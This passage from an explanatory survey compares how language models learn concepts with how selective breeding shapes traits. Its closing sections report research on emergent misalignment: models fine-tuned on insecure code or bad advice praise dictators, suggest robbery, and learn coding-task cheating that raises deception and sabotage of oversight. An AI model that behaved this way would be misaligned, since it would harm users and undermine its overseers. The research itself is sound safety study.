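| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early model relied mostly on latents for particular words and word endings, and the later ones more on latents for whole grammatical groups. The change continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had already levelled off above 90%. BLOOM, a multilingual model, similarly shifted from latents for a single language to latents shared by several languages, especially those written in the Latin script.

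This evidence is stronger than a list of latents because it includes their effects on the output. However, those effects are estimates from gradients, and people interpreted only the ten most important latents for each checkpoint. The shares show when a latent mattered for agreement, which may be long after it formed. As with any sparse autoencoder, how finely the concepts are resolved also depends partly on the dictionary, which had about 16,000 latents.

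### Concept Energy

A concept may start to affect training before a probe can read it well. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure of this, Concept Energy, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They first train a probe for a concept and take the subspace it uses. For each word the model predicts, they then calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to the representation, which shows how small changes to the representation would affect the loss. The share of the gradient that lies in the concept's subspace is

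share = Σ |Uᵀg|² / Σ |g|²

where Uᵀg is the part of g inside the subspace. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions would get a share of k/d on average, so they compute

engagement = log₂(share / (k/d))

Concept Energy is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for a control task with random labels. For example, a subspace of 16 directions out of 1,024 would get 1/64 of the gradient by chance. If the concept's subspace gets 1/8, which is 8 times that share, its engagement is log₂ 8 = 3. If the control's subspace gets 1/32, its engagement is log₂ 2 = 1, and the Concept Energy is 3 − 1 = 2.

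Wang and colleagues measured 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were statistics such as how common a word is, four were grammatical, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a word names a person or a place. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the fastest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. In most of the other cases, the two were too close together to tell which came first.

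Choosing the first peak favours this result because many curves have several peaks. The highest peak came first for 8 concepts in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one. The time by which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came first for only 4 concepts in each. The loss therefore often becomes sensitive to a concept before the concept is easy to read, but much of that sensitivity comes later.

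About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some concepts gained energy again after their probe scores had levelled off. Training may therefore return to a concept that seemed, from its probe scores, to be already learned, which is compatible with the theory of consistent directions. But Wang and colleagues point out that Concept Energy does not show that the model uses the concept. The 12 concepts also include no nested concepts, such as dog and golden retriever, so the results provide little evidence about whether broad concepts come first.

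### Whether the findings conflict

Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, whereas Bayazit and colleagues found latents for specific words before latents for abstract groups. The two results mostly concern different things. In the theory, every item has its own input, so a canary is already distinct from other items when training starts, and the network only has to learn which items to treat alike and which to treat differently. A language model also receives a separate vector for each token, and Ge and colleagues found latents for single tokens even in an untrained network. A latent for "woman" may therefore show only that the model has kept information about its input, not that it has learned how women differ from men or children.

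The later latents are also less broad than "abstract" suggests, since nouns formed from verbs are a fairly fine category within nouns. Both results would fit a model that starts with the identity of each word, learns to separate nouns from verbs, and then learns finer kinds of noun.

Probes give some support for this account. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that by step 512, half of 35 word categories were readable from the vectors Pythia-1B uses to score possible next words. At about 2 million tokens per step, that is close to the 1-billion-token checkpoint where Bayazit and colleagues found mostly latents for specific words. The model apparently had broad categories by then, even if the latents that mattered most for agreement were narrower. The comparison is rough, because the two studies covered different parts of the model and the threshold for "readable" was low.

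Word frequency could produce a real conflict between studies' findings about order. A network gets far more training on a very common word than on a broad category of rare ones, so it may learn facts about the common word first. Form and meaning may also develop at different speeds. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia's learning of word forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, while its representations of word meanings settled only after 100 billion. A study of verb agreement and a study of dog breeds could therefore find different orders in the same model.

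Researchers could settle the question with Sobotka and colleagues' invented tree. They could make every entity and property equally frequent, save many checkpoints while a model learns the tree, and record when probes can first decode each level. They could also train crosscoders of several sizes on the same checkpoints and remove latents to see which affect the model's predictions about shared properties. The theory predicts that the model will use the broadest split first. If the model instead predicts those properties from latents for individual entities, and uses the categories only later, specific knowledge comes first.

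The order in which broad and fine concepts form may depend on the size of the model. When Sobotka and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data, the larger ones memorised individual facts faster but generalised less along the concept hierarchy. A large model may be able to learn facts about each dog breed separately before it needs the concept of a dog.

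## How finely artificial selection can shape a trait

People who think gradient descent forms fine-grained concepts often compare it to breeding, and expect gradient descent to be more precise. Geneticists have measured how precise breeding is. A breeder who wants calmer dogs usually wants to leave their coats and health unchanged, so the question is again separability, this time of traits rather than concepts.

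### The breeder's equation

Two dogs can differ in calmness because they inherited different genes or because they grew up in different homes, but only genetic differences pass to their puppies. The heritability of a trait, written h², is the share of its variation in a population that comes from inherited differences. It depends on the population as well as the trait. In a kennel of clones, calmness would have a heritability of zero, however much genes affect it, because the dogs would have no inherited differences.

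Breeders predict their progress with the breeder's equation:

R = h² · S

Here S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the whole population's, and R is how far the next generation's average moves. Biologists use the same equation for wild animals. *Adaptation potential of the copepod Eurytemora affinis*, for instance, applies it to a small crustacean in the warming Baltic Sea.

In practice a breeder decides what fraction of the animals to keep. If the trait follows a normal curve, that fraction determines S. The selection intensity i is S measured in standard deviations. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives it as the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction kept. For the top 10%, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the average and the height there is 0.1755, so i is 1.755. Halving the fraction kept to 5%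 raises i only to 2.06, according to *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple*.

With a heritability of 0.3, the average of the chosen trait moves by 1.755 × 0.3, or about 0.53 standard deviations, in each generation. At that rate, ten generations would take the average animal beyond almost any member of the original population. In practice, progress tends to slow because selection uses up the variation it depends on.

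Other traits move too. The genetic correlation r between two traits measures how far the same inherited differences affect both, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 or −1 (complete overlap). *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females*, a study of beef cattle, uses the standard formula for the correlated response, which is the change in a trait that nobody selected for:

CR = i · r · h₁ · h₂ · σ₂

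where h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. If both heritabilities are 0.3 and r is 0.5, the second trait moves by 1.755 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.26 standard deviations, which is half as far as the chosen one.

Two traits can be genetically correlated because one gene affects both (pleiotropy), or because separate genes sit close together on a chromosome, so that animals usually inherit them together (linkage). Linkage weakens over the generations as chromosomes exchange segments. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, describe crosses between wild and domestic chickens in which several domestication traits at first seemed to come from the same places in the genome. After more generations of interbreeding, the traits turned out to come from separate but neighbouring places.

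### Changing one trait alone

A breeder can cancel a correlated response by selecting on both traits at once. Suppose the measured values of the same two traits also have a correlation of 0.5. If the breeder scores each animal by its value on the first trait minus half its value on the second, and keeps the top 10%, the first trait rises by about 0.46 standard deviations a generation and the second does not change. That is only 13% less progress on the first trait than the breeder would make by selecting on it alone.

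Selection separates two traits much more slowly when they are nearly the same. Progress falls to √(1 − r²) of its usual rate, where r is the correlation between the traits. At a correlation of 0.95, the rate is about 31% of normal, and the first trait moves by only 0.16. At a correlation of exactly 1, the breeder cannot separate them. Most genetic correlations are well below 1, so they slow separate change without preventing it. In the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, breeders changed the sizes of different eyespots on the wings independently, but attempts to do the same with the spots' colours failed.

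The method works only for traits that the breeder measures. An unmeasured trait still moves with the others.

### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known experiment on correlated responses began in Novosibirsk in 1959. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to know whether breeding only for tameness would also produce the other traits that domestic animals tend to share, such as patched coats and floppy ears (Dugatkin, 2018). Biologists now call these traits the domestication syndrome.

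Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. *Human Social Evolution* (Shilton, Breski and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. An experimenter put a gloved hand into each young fox's cage and recorded how the fox reacted. The tamest foxes, about 10% of each generation, became parents. The foxes received no training and had little other contact with people, so the differences between generations were mostly genetic. Within about ten generations, many foxes sought out human attention instead of fleeing or biting.

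The researchers also reported physical changes in the tame foxes: white patches, floppy ears, curled tails, a longer breeding season and, later, shorter and wider faces. These foxes had lower levels of stress hormones and more serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) collected the published frequencies of several of these traits.

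| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The side effects are much weaker than popular accounts suggest. Nearly 90% of the tame foxes had no white patches, and only about one in 435 had ears that were slow to stand up, hardly more than in the unselected line.

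### The dispute over the founding stock

Lord and colleagues object that Belyaev did not start with wild foxes. His animals descended from stock that farmers on Prince Edward Island, Canada, had bred since the late 1800s, and a fur promoter shipped 65 pairs from there to Russia in 1928. The farmers selected for unusual coats, including white markings, and photographs from the 1920s show foxes that let people feed and hold them. Some adults had floppy ears. If the founders were already friendly and had white markings, the experiment did not create these traits, and the rapid change in behaviour is less surprising.

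They also propose three conditions for calling a trait a by-product of tameness. It must appear or spread when selection for tameness begins, it must be significantly more common in the selected population, and within that population the tamer animals must be more likely to have it. They found no trait, in the foxes or any other species, that met all three. For most of the fox traits, nobody had published data on the third condition.

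Chance is another possible explanation. Trait frequencies in a small population can shift sharply from one generation to the next because few animals become parents. The foxes went through at least three such bottlenecks: the founding of the Canadian farms, the shipment to Russia and the start of the experiment. Both of Belyaev's lines also remained small afterwards. Shilton and colleagues report that a line he bred for fearful aggression developed white patches too, which would be odd if the patches came from tameness. They suggest that both kinds of selection may have altered the same developmental pathway, but chance would also explain the patches in both lines.

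Several biologists have defended the experiment. In *The domestication of the larynx*, Lesch and Fitch (2024) point out that the Russian team knew where its foxes came from and always compared the tame line with unselected foxes from the same founders. That comparison answers the objection about Canada, since both lines have the same ancestry. The comparison doesn't rule out chance, because two small lines will drift apart even if nobody selects for anything.

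The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that finding parts of the syndrome in the founders cannot show that the syndrome does not exist, as *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) reports. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a comment by Dominic Wright and colleagues on the paper by Lord and colleagues, calls that paper's three conditions too restrictive. These replies defend the idea that domestic animals have something in common, but give little support to the narrower claim that selecting for tameness caused the foxes' patches.

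*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared small samples of skulls from tame, unselected farm and wild foxes. Skull shape differed significantly between the tame and unselected farm foxes, but wild foxes differed more from either farm line. Most of the change had therefore happened on the farms before Belyaev's selection.

### Tame rats

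Lesch and Fitch also reply that the experiment worked again with wild-caught rats. Lord and colleagues note that those rats had been living close to people, so they may not have been fully wild either, but they did not come from decades of fur farming. Their behaviour changed significantly within 13 generations. Rats bred for tameness also had smaller adrenal glands and lower stress hormone levels than rats from a second line bred for aggression.

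Albert, Carlborg and colleagues (2009) crossed the two rat lines after more than 60 generations of selection to find out which side effects share genes with tameness. In *Genetic architecture of tameness in a rat model of animal domestication*, they report measuring 45 traits in over 700 descendants. Crossing mixes the two sets of genes, so traits tend to separate unless they depend on the same genes. They found two regions of the genome with a significant effect on tameness, which overlapped with regions that affect anxiety and adrenal gland weight. A different region affected white spots and had no significant effect on tameness.

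This is better evidence than the fox frequencies because it tests the association directly. The link between tameness and stress looks real, though a single region can contain many genes. White spots and tameness have largely separate causes in these rats, so a breeder could, in principle, have kept one without the other.

Selecting rats by their reaction to a human hand also changed how they reacted to other things. *Defensive reactions of “wild‐type” and “Domesticated” wild rats to approach and contact* (1994) reports that the tame rats startled less when someone clapped and defended themselves less against an anaesthetised rat. Selection seems to have acted on a fairly broad tendency to feel threatened, which included fear of people. Similarly, chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals, so the foxes' breeding season may have lengthened simply because they were calmer. Calmness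 and a longer breeding season would be much harder to separate than tameness and coat colour.

### How much breed says about a dog

Dogs are the largest body of evidence on selective breeding, but two of the most widely cited figures appear to contradict each other.

Morrill and colleagues (2022), in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, surveyed the owners of 18,385 purebred and mixed-breed dogs about their dogs' behaviour and sequenced the DNA of 2,155 of the dogs. Most behavioural traits had a heritability above 25%, but breed explained only 9% of the behavioural variation among individual dogs. The researchers found 11 places in the genome significantly linked to behaviour, and these did not differ unusually between breeds. They propose that the behaviours people associate with breeds mostly evolved over thousands of years before modern breeds existed,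 and that breeders have since mainly changed how dogs look.

*Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* (Shan, Xu and Brenig, 2021) cites an average heritability of 0.51 for 14 behavioural traits from earlier work. Values reached 0.68 for aggression towards strangers and 0.73 for trainability.

Both can be true because the 0.51 describes variation among breed averages, not among individual dogs, and averaging removes most of the individual variation. Suppose the total variation in a trait is 100 units, with 9 between breeds and 91 between dogs of the same breed. If researchers average 100 dogs from each breed, the individual variation shrinks to 91/100, or 0.91 units, while the 9 units between breeds remain. Lasting differences between breeds then make up about 91% of the variation in the averages. Genes could easily account for half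 of the variation in the averages, even though breed explains only 9% of the variation among individual dogs.

A 9% share makes breed a weak guide to an individual dog. If one breed's average is one standard deviation above the typical breed's and another's is one below, a randomly chosen dog from the first would outscore a randomly chosen dog from the second about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

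The higher figure may also be somewhat inflated, because the behavioural scores came from owners, who know their breed's reputation, and related breeds often have similar reputations. But the lower figure covers many behaviours, most of which breeders never deliberately selected for. The differences could be much larger in the few behaviours that breeders cared about most.

### Herding and pointing

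Working dogs are the strongest evidence that selection can be precise. A hunting wolf stares at its prey, stalks it, chases it, bites it and kills it. A herding dog stops before the bite. Shan and colleagues describe herding as predation in which breeders have amplified the staring, stalking and chasing and suppressed the crushing and killing. Similarly, a pointing dog that finds game freezes facing it, where another dog would rush in.

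Breeders moved stalking and biting in opposite directions in dogs, even though both are part of predatory behaviour and presumably have many genes in common. They could not have done this by selecting only for how predatory a dog was overall. They could select for both traits at once because anyone watching a dog with sheep can see both the stalk and the bite.

They also worked with behaviour that already existed. *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* notes that domestication mostly changes how often behaviours occur and how strong a stimulus is needed to trigger them, and rarely changes which behaviours an animal is capable of. Breeders who start with dogs that already show the wanted behaviour can get results quickly. Lord and colleagues cite a study of nervousness in dogs that found a change within three generations.

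Breeding has shaped the sequence of actions in herding quite finely, but it has only coarsely shaped what triggers it. Herding dogs without training or work sometimes herd other animals, including people. Much of a working dog's restraint comes from its trainer, so its behavior on a farm is evidence of both breeding and learning.

The genetic differences between herding dogs and other breeds are also less distinct than the behavioural ones. Shan and colleagues compared the genomes of 55 dogs from herding breeds with those of 213 other dogs and found 44 variants that were significantly more common in the herding dogs, but none comes close to separating the two groups. One of the most widespread variants made up 82% of the gene copies in herding dogs and 33% in the others, and many made up less than a fifth of the copies even in herding dogs. The researchers classified the dogs by breed, mostly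 following the American Kennel Club, and did not observe them working, so some of the variants may affect other traits that herding breeds share.

### Rich behaviour from a small genome

Genes can specify quite detailed behavior. Spiders build webs without lessons, and rats are born afraid of the smell of foxes. Yet *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the human genome holds around 10⁹ bits of information, while listing the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. The genome is therefore too small to list them all, by a factor of hundreds of thousands or more.

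Their answer is that genes encode rules for wiring neurons. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes a few words and can wire a network of any size. To find out whether compact rules can also produce specific abilities, they used two artificial networks. The larger one, which stands for the brain, does a task. The smaller one, which stands for the genome, receives the labels of two neurons in the larger network, each a string of ten or so zeros and ones, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training repeats a cycle:

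1. The small network generates all the weights of the large one.
2. The large network practises its task briefly by gradient descent.
3. The small network learns to reproduce the changed weights as well as it can.

After many cycles, the researchers generate the large network once more and test it before any training. In the main example, the network had 636,010 weights and constants, and its task was to recognise handwritten digits.

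| Size of the "genome" | Compression | Correct without practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,973 numbers | 322 times | 94% |
| 613 numbers | 1,038 times | 79% |

Ordinary training of the full network reached about 98% accuracy, and guessing would give 10%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had encoded a particular arrangement of weights, not just a good mixture of large and small ones. Similar methods achieved 92-fold compression on a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, with 76% accuracy compared with 89% after full training. They achieved about 3,500-fold compression on a network that plays a video game, with little loss in performance.

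The results count against the claim that genes cannot carry fine structure. A few hundred numbers were enough to tell ten digits apart, and a real genome holds far more. The results are weaker evidence about evolution, because they show that a compact description exists but not that selection could find it. The researchers optimised both networks by gradient descent and passed what the large network had learned directly back to the small one, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

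These experiments also do not refute Alex Turner's argument that genes cannot directly target learned concepts. The layout of the inputs never changes, so the rules can refer to fixed positions. This is a fair model of an inborn response to a smell, but not of a response to a concept that each brain learns separately.

Compression also affected which features carried over to new tasks. The researchers retrained a photograph-sorting network to read house numbers. It reached 50% accuracy about 1.5 times faster when they generated its first layer from the compressed rules than when they copied that layer directly. Generating the last two layers this way made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers contain general visual features, while the last layers are specific to the original categories. A small genome may therefore be better suited to encoding broad distinctions than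 fine ones that differ between environments.

### The two update rules side by side

The formula for correlated response extends to any number of traits. Write the average of each trait as a list z. The change in one generation is

Δz = G · β

The selection gradient β has one entry per trait, measuring how strongly selection favours an increase in that trait when the others stay the same. G is the genetic covariance matrix, a table of how much inherited variation each trait has and how much each pair of traits shares. In the earlier example, the diagonal entries of G are 0.3 and the others are 0.15. Selecting on the first trait alone makes β equal to (1.755, 0), which gives changes of 0.53 and 0.26, as before.

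A step of gradient descent has nearly the same form. Let f(x) be a network's output on an input x, such as the score it gives to a photograph of a golden retriever. Training on x moves every weight in proportion to its influence on f(x). The output on another input x′ then changes by about

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · (∂L/∂f(x)) · K(x, x′)

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here η is the learning rate and ∇f(x) lists how much each weight influences the output on x. K is the overlap between two such lists, and researchers call the table of all these overlaps the neural tangent kernel. If the same weights matter for both photographs, training on one changes the output on the other. If the lists have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.5, a step that raises the score for the golden retriever by 0.53 raises the score for a Labrador by about 0.26, as in the breeding example.

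The following argument is derived from the two formulas, not from experiments. Imagine a population of copies of one network, in which every weight varies slightly and independently with variance σ². If we treat the outputs on different inputs as traits, the covariance between any two of them is σ² · K(x, x′). G is therefore K multiplied by a constant, so selective breeding and gradient descent would spread a change across the outputs in the same proportions. With either method, to raise the golden retriever's score while holding the Labrador's fixed, the weights have to move 1/√(1 − r²) times as far as they would to raise it alone, where r is the cosine. That is 1.15 times as far for a cosine of 0.5 and 3.2 times for 0.95. If similar breeds depend on similar weights, fine distinctions require the largest increase in weight movement.

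The changes gradient descent makes can spread beyond their target, so any advantage in precision over breeding has to come from what developers can do with it. What they can do differs from what breeders can do in several ways.

Breeding and language model training differ most in the signal that guides them. When a breeder keeps one animal in ten, each decision to accept or reject carries less than half a bit of information on average. A language model's errors on single words give its equivalent of β millions of entries, some pushing an output up and others holding a similar one in place. A breeder can select this way on only a handful of traits, each of which someone has to measure in every animal.

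Training also takes far more steps than breeding. Foxes breed once a year, so Belyaev's line must have had fewer than 70 generations, while GPT-2 small had 400,000 training steps in Jian and Manning's study. If one step on golden retrievers disturbs the output for Labradors, a later batch that includes Labradors can correct this. A developer can also save a copy of the network and return to it, but a breeder can't recover a gene that the population has lost.

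Breeding has an advantage over training because each generation of recombination weakens the correlations that come from linkage, as in the chickens, even if the breeder does nothing. The overlaps in K also change as a network learns, but nothing in the update rule tends to reduce them for inputs missing from the training data.

A developer can directly shape a model's output only for inputs in the training examples. Training changes the output for any other input only through that input's overlap with the examples. The tame rats' response to an anaesthetised rat changed in the same way, although it was not part of the selection. A developer can at least calculate the overlap between any two inputs before taking a training step, whereas breeders have to estimate genetic correlations from relatives, usually with large errors. But a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could list,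 and the calculation covers only those someone thought to check.

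## Whether training on a narrow behaviour changes only that behaviour

The side effects of training a language model can show how broad a concept the training changed. Suppose developers train a model only on bad medical advice. If the model represents bad medical advice as a separate behaviour, its answers about money or cooking should stay much the same. If training instead strengthens a broad concept such as "a reckless adviser", its answers should get worse on every subject. Similarly, the tame rats' weaker reaction to a clap suggested that selection had acted on a general sense of threat.

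### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to behave badly on questions unrelated to programming, sometimes praising dictators or suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of the answers to eight questions they had selected and 6% of the answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

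They also trained a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the two sets of training text are almost identical but imply different intentions.

Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation of the spread. In the first, the examples act as evidence about who is writing. Someone who hands insecure code to an unsuspecting user is probably careless or malicious in other ways too, so a model that represents the writer's character would revise that representation, which would affect its answers on every subject. In the second, the spread is a by-product of gradient overlap, because some of the weights that training changes to produce insecure code also affect unrelated answers.

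A calculation with invented numbers shows why the security-course result favours the first explanation. Suppose a model initially gives a writer a 1% chance of being malicious, and predicts insecure code in 80% of malicious writers' answers and 5% of other writers' answers. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the writer is malicious by 80/5 = 16. The probability rises from 1% to 14% after one example, 72% after two and 98% after three. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, both kinds of writer would supply it, so the examples do not change the odds. Gradient descent favours models whose predictions match this calculation, though it does not carry out the calculation explicitly.

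### A concept of a bad character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They fine-tuned copies of the model on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. All of these copies became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct advice did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

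The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has. Some of the trained o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

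The researchers looked for the representation using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activity on ordinary text. They picked 1,000 latents that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The most effective, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour.

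The researchers chose these latents for their effect on misalignment, so the size of the effect is unsurprising. The same latents also worked in models trained on quite different subjects, which is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. This is good evidence for a shared concept broader than "bad car advice", but weaker evidence for a single concept of bad character, since ten latents had the effect and a dictionary of another size might divide them differently.

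The effects of narrow training sometimes spread less widely. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. "Cheating" may be a concept broader than a single coding trick but narrower than bad character.

### Removing the character during training

Wang and colleagues identified their latents after seeing what fine-tuning had changed, whereas Nadaf chose the concept in advance. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, the same answer twice, after an instruction that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Any difference between the two representations of the answer therefore came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, extreme sports and code, and extracted a subspace of four dimensions,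 out of 5,120, for each.

The overlap between two such subspaces is

overlap = (1/4) · Σ cos² θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the four angles between them. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and two random subspaces would score about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. The four persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, which corresponds to angles of around 45 degrees. The subjects therefore share much of the distinction between reckless and cautious speakers, but each also has a part of its own.

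Nadaf also found a large overlap between subjects, 0.80, when contrasting writing styles instead of characters. However, the shared persona subspace was mostly separate from the shared style subspace, with an overlap of 0.18. Both subspaces existed before the model received any harmful fine-tuning, but developers had already trained it as an assistant. The results therefore can't establish whether the persona subspace came from reading text or from the assistant training.

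Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activity at every step. The table compares this with two methods that restrict the weight updates instead. The last column shows how well the model learned the behaviour in its training examples, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change made during training | Broadly misaligned answers | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
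| None | 27.7% | 0.90 |
| Persona subspace removed from activity | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight updates | 26.6% | 0.82 |
| Only the persona part of weight updates kept | 11.5% | 0.51 |

Removing a random subspace of the same size from the activity left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45% of its answers misaligned. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the subspace, and that harmful training affects other behaviour through it.

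The results are much less encouraging about whether the broad misbehaviour can be separated from the trained behaviour. The two rise and fall together in every row, and the one change that eliminated the broad misbehaviour also eliminated the trained behaviour. This is partly because Nadaf scored both on the same alignment scale, so anything that makes all answers more aligned lowers both.

We would also expect this result if the two concepts are nested, since giving reckless medical advice is one way of being reckless. As with dogs and golden retrievers, researchers could then change the narrower concept without changing the broader one, but not the reverse. A more informative test would therefore remove only the part of the subspace that is specific to medicine and check whether the model still becomes reckless about money.

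The random subspace is a fairly weak control because it probably carries much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace, and removing any heavily used subspace might disrupt learning. Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity, or test whether the altered model could still portray a bad character when asked. But the persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, and removing only the part unrelated to that direction still eliminated the misbehaviour.

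The study also failed to reproduce the security-course result. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of the expected order. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction by calculating how the first training step would affect the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code raised this preference about 7% more than the teaching version did. But ordinary chat data raised it more than either, so the effect of the first step is a poor guide to which training data will eventually make a model misbehave.

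If the examples are evidence about a character, bad advice on several subjects should be more convincing than the same amount on one. Nadaf found a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance. With the total amount of training text held fixed, training on bad advice about four subjects together led to 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects. Training on good advice about the same four subjects led to only 1.0%.

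### Coarser characters

Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to tell characters apart. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four large models to play 100 people and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at the ends of the scale. After training on insecure code, 73% were, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The models also answered less consistently when they were asked the same question again as the same character. GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format, so it had not just lost the ability to follow the instructions.

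The shift towards all-or-nothing answers suggests that training on a narrow behaviour can make a model's concepts less detailed, even those far from that behaviour. But much of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, and by 60% after training on secure code. The characters' average answers also moved further apart after the harmful training, which would be odd if the model had stopped distinguishing them. In Qwen3-235B, one of the models, the internal representations of 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after the harmful training, which is better evidence of a loss of detail than the questionnaire.

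### How robust the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made it broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this, and a second round of risky advice then seemed to have no such effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

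They conclude that both misalignment and its cure depend on superficial features of the data. Their results support the claim about the cure better than the claim about misalignment, since they reproduced the misalignment itself. The result for the cure is a reason for caution about other quick cures, such as the 200 harmless examples that Wang and colleagues found fully reversed the effect of insecure code.

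The measurements are also sensitive to how answers are scored. In most studies, another language model judges each answer, scoring it from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the misalignment rate for identical answers shifted substantially with the judge and the thresholds. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so a small change in how it scores could move many answers across the threshold of 30.

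Domingues and colleagues also object that a single rate hides which behaviours have changed. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measure the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

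where r is the proportion of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 60% to 80% gives a Δ of 0.5, while a rise from 0 to 20% gives 0.2.

Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets. The average Δ ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The near-zero result may have a technical cause, because the training method updated only some parts of that model's unusual architecture. Control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, barely changed.

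Fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions often misbehaved in different ways. The largest difference in any one behaviour between two such models was typically 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce. Training on insecure code, the original example, produced an average misalignment rate of 0% on the eight questions across all the models, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. The change in these models was therefore narrower than in GPT-4o, and the eight questions did not detect it.

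These findings fit a broad tendency to misbehave plus several more specific ones better than they fit a single shift from good to bad character. The broad tendency may play a large role, since the rate on the eight questions explained about 60% of the variation in the eight behaviours. The presence of several tendencies also agrees with Wang and colleagues, who found ten latents instead of one. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In the more fragile models, some wrong answers that look like misbehaviour may also come from a loss of ability.

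### Predicting where it will appear

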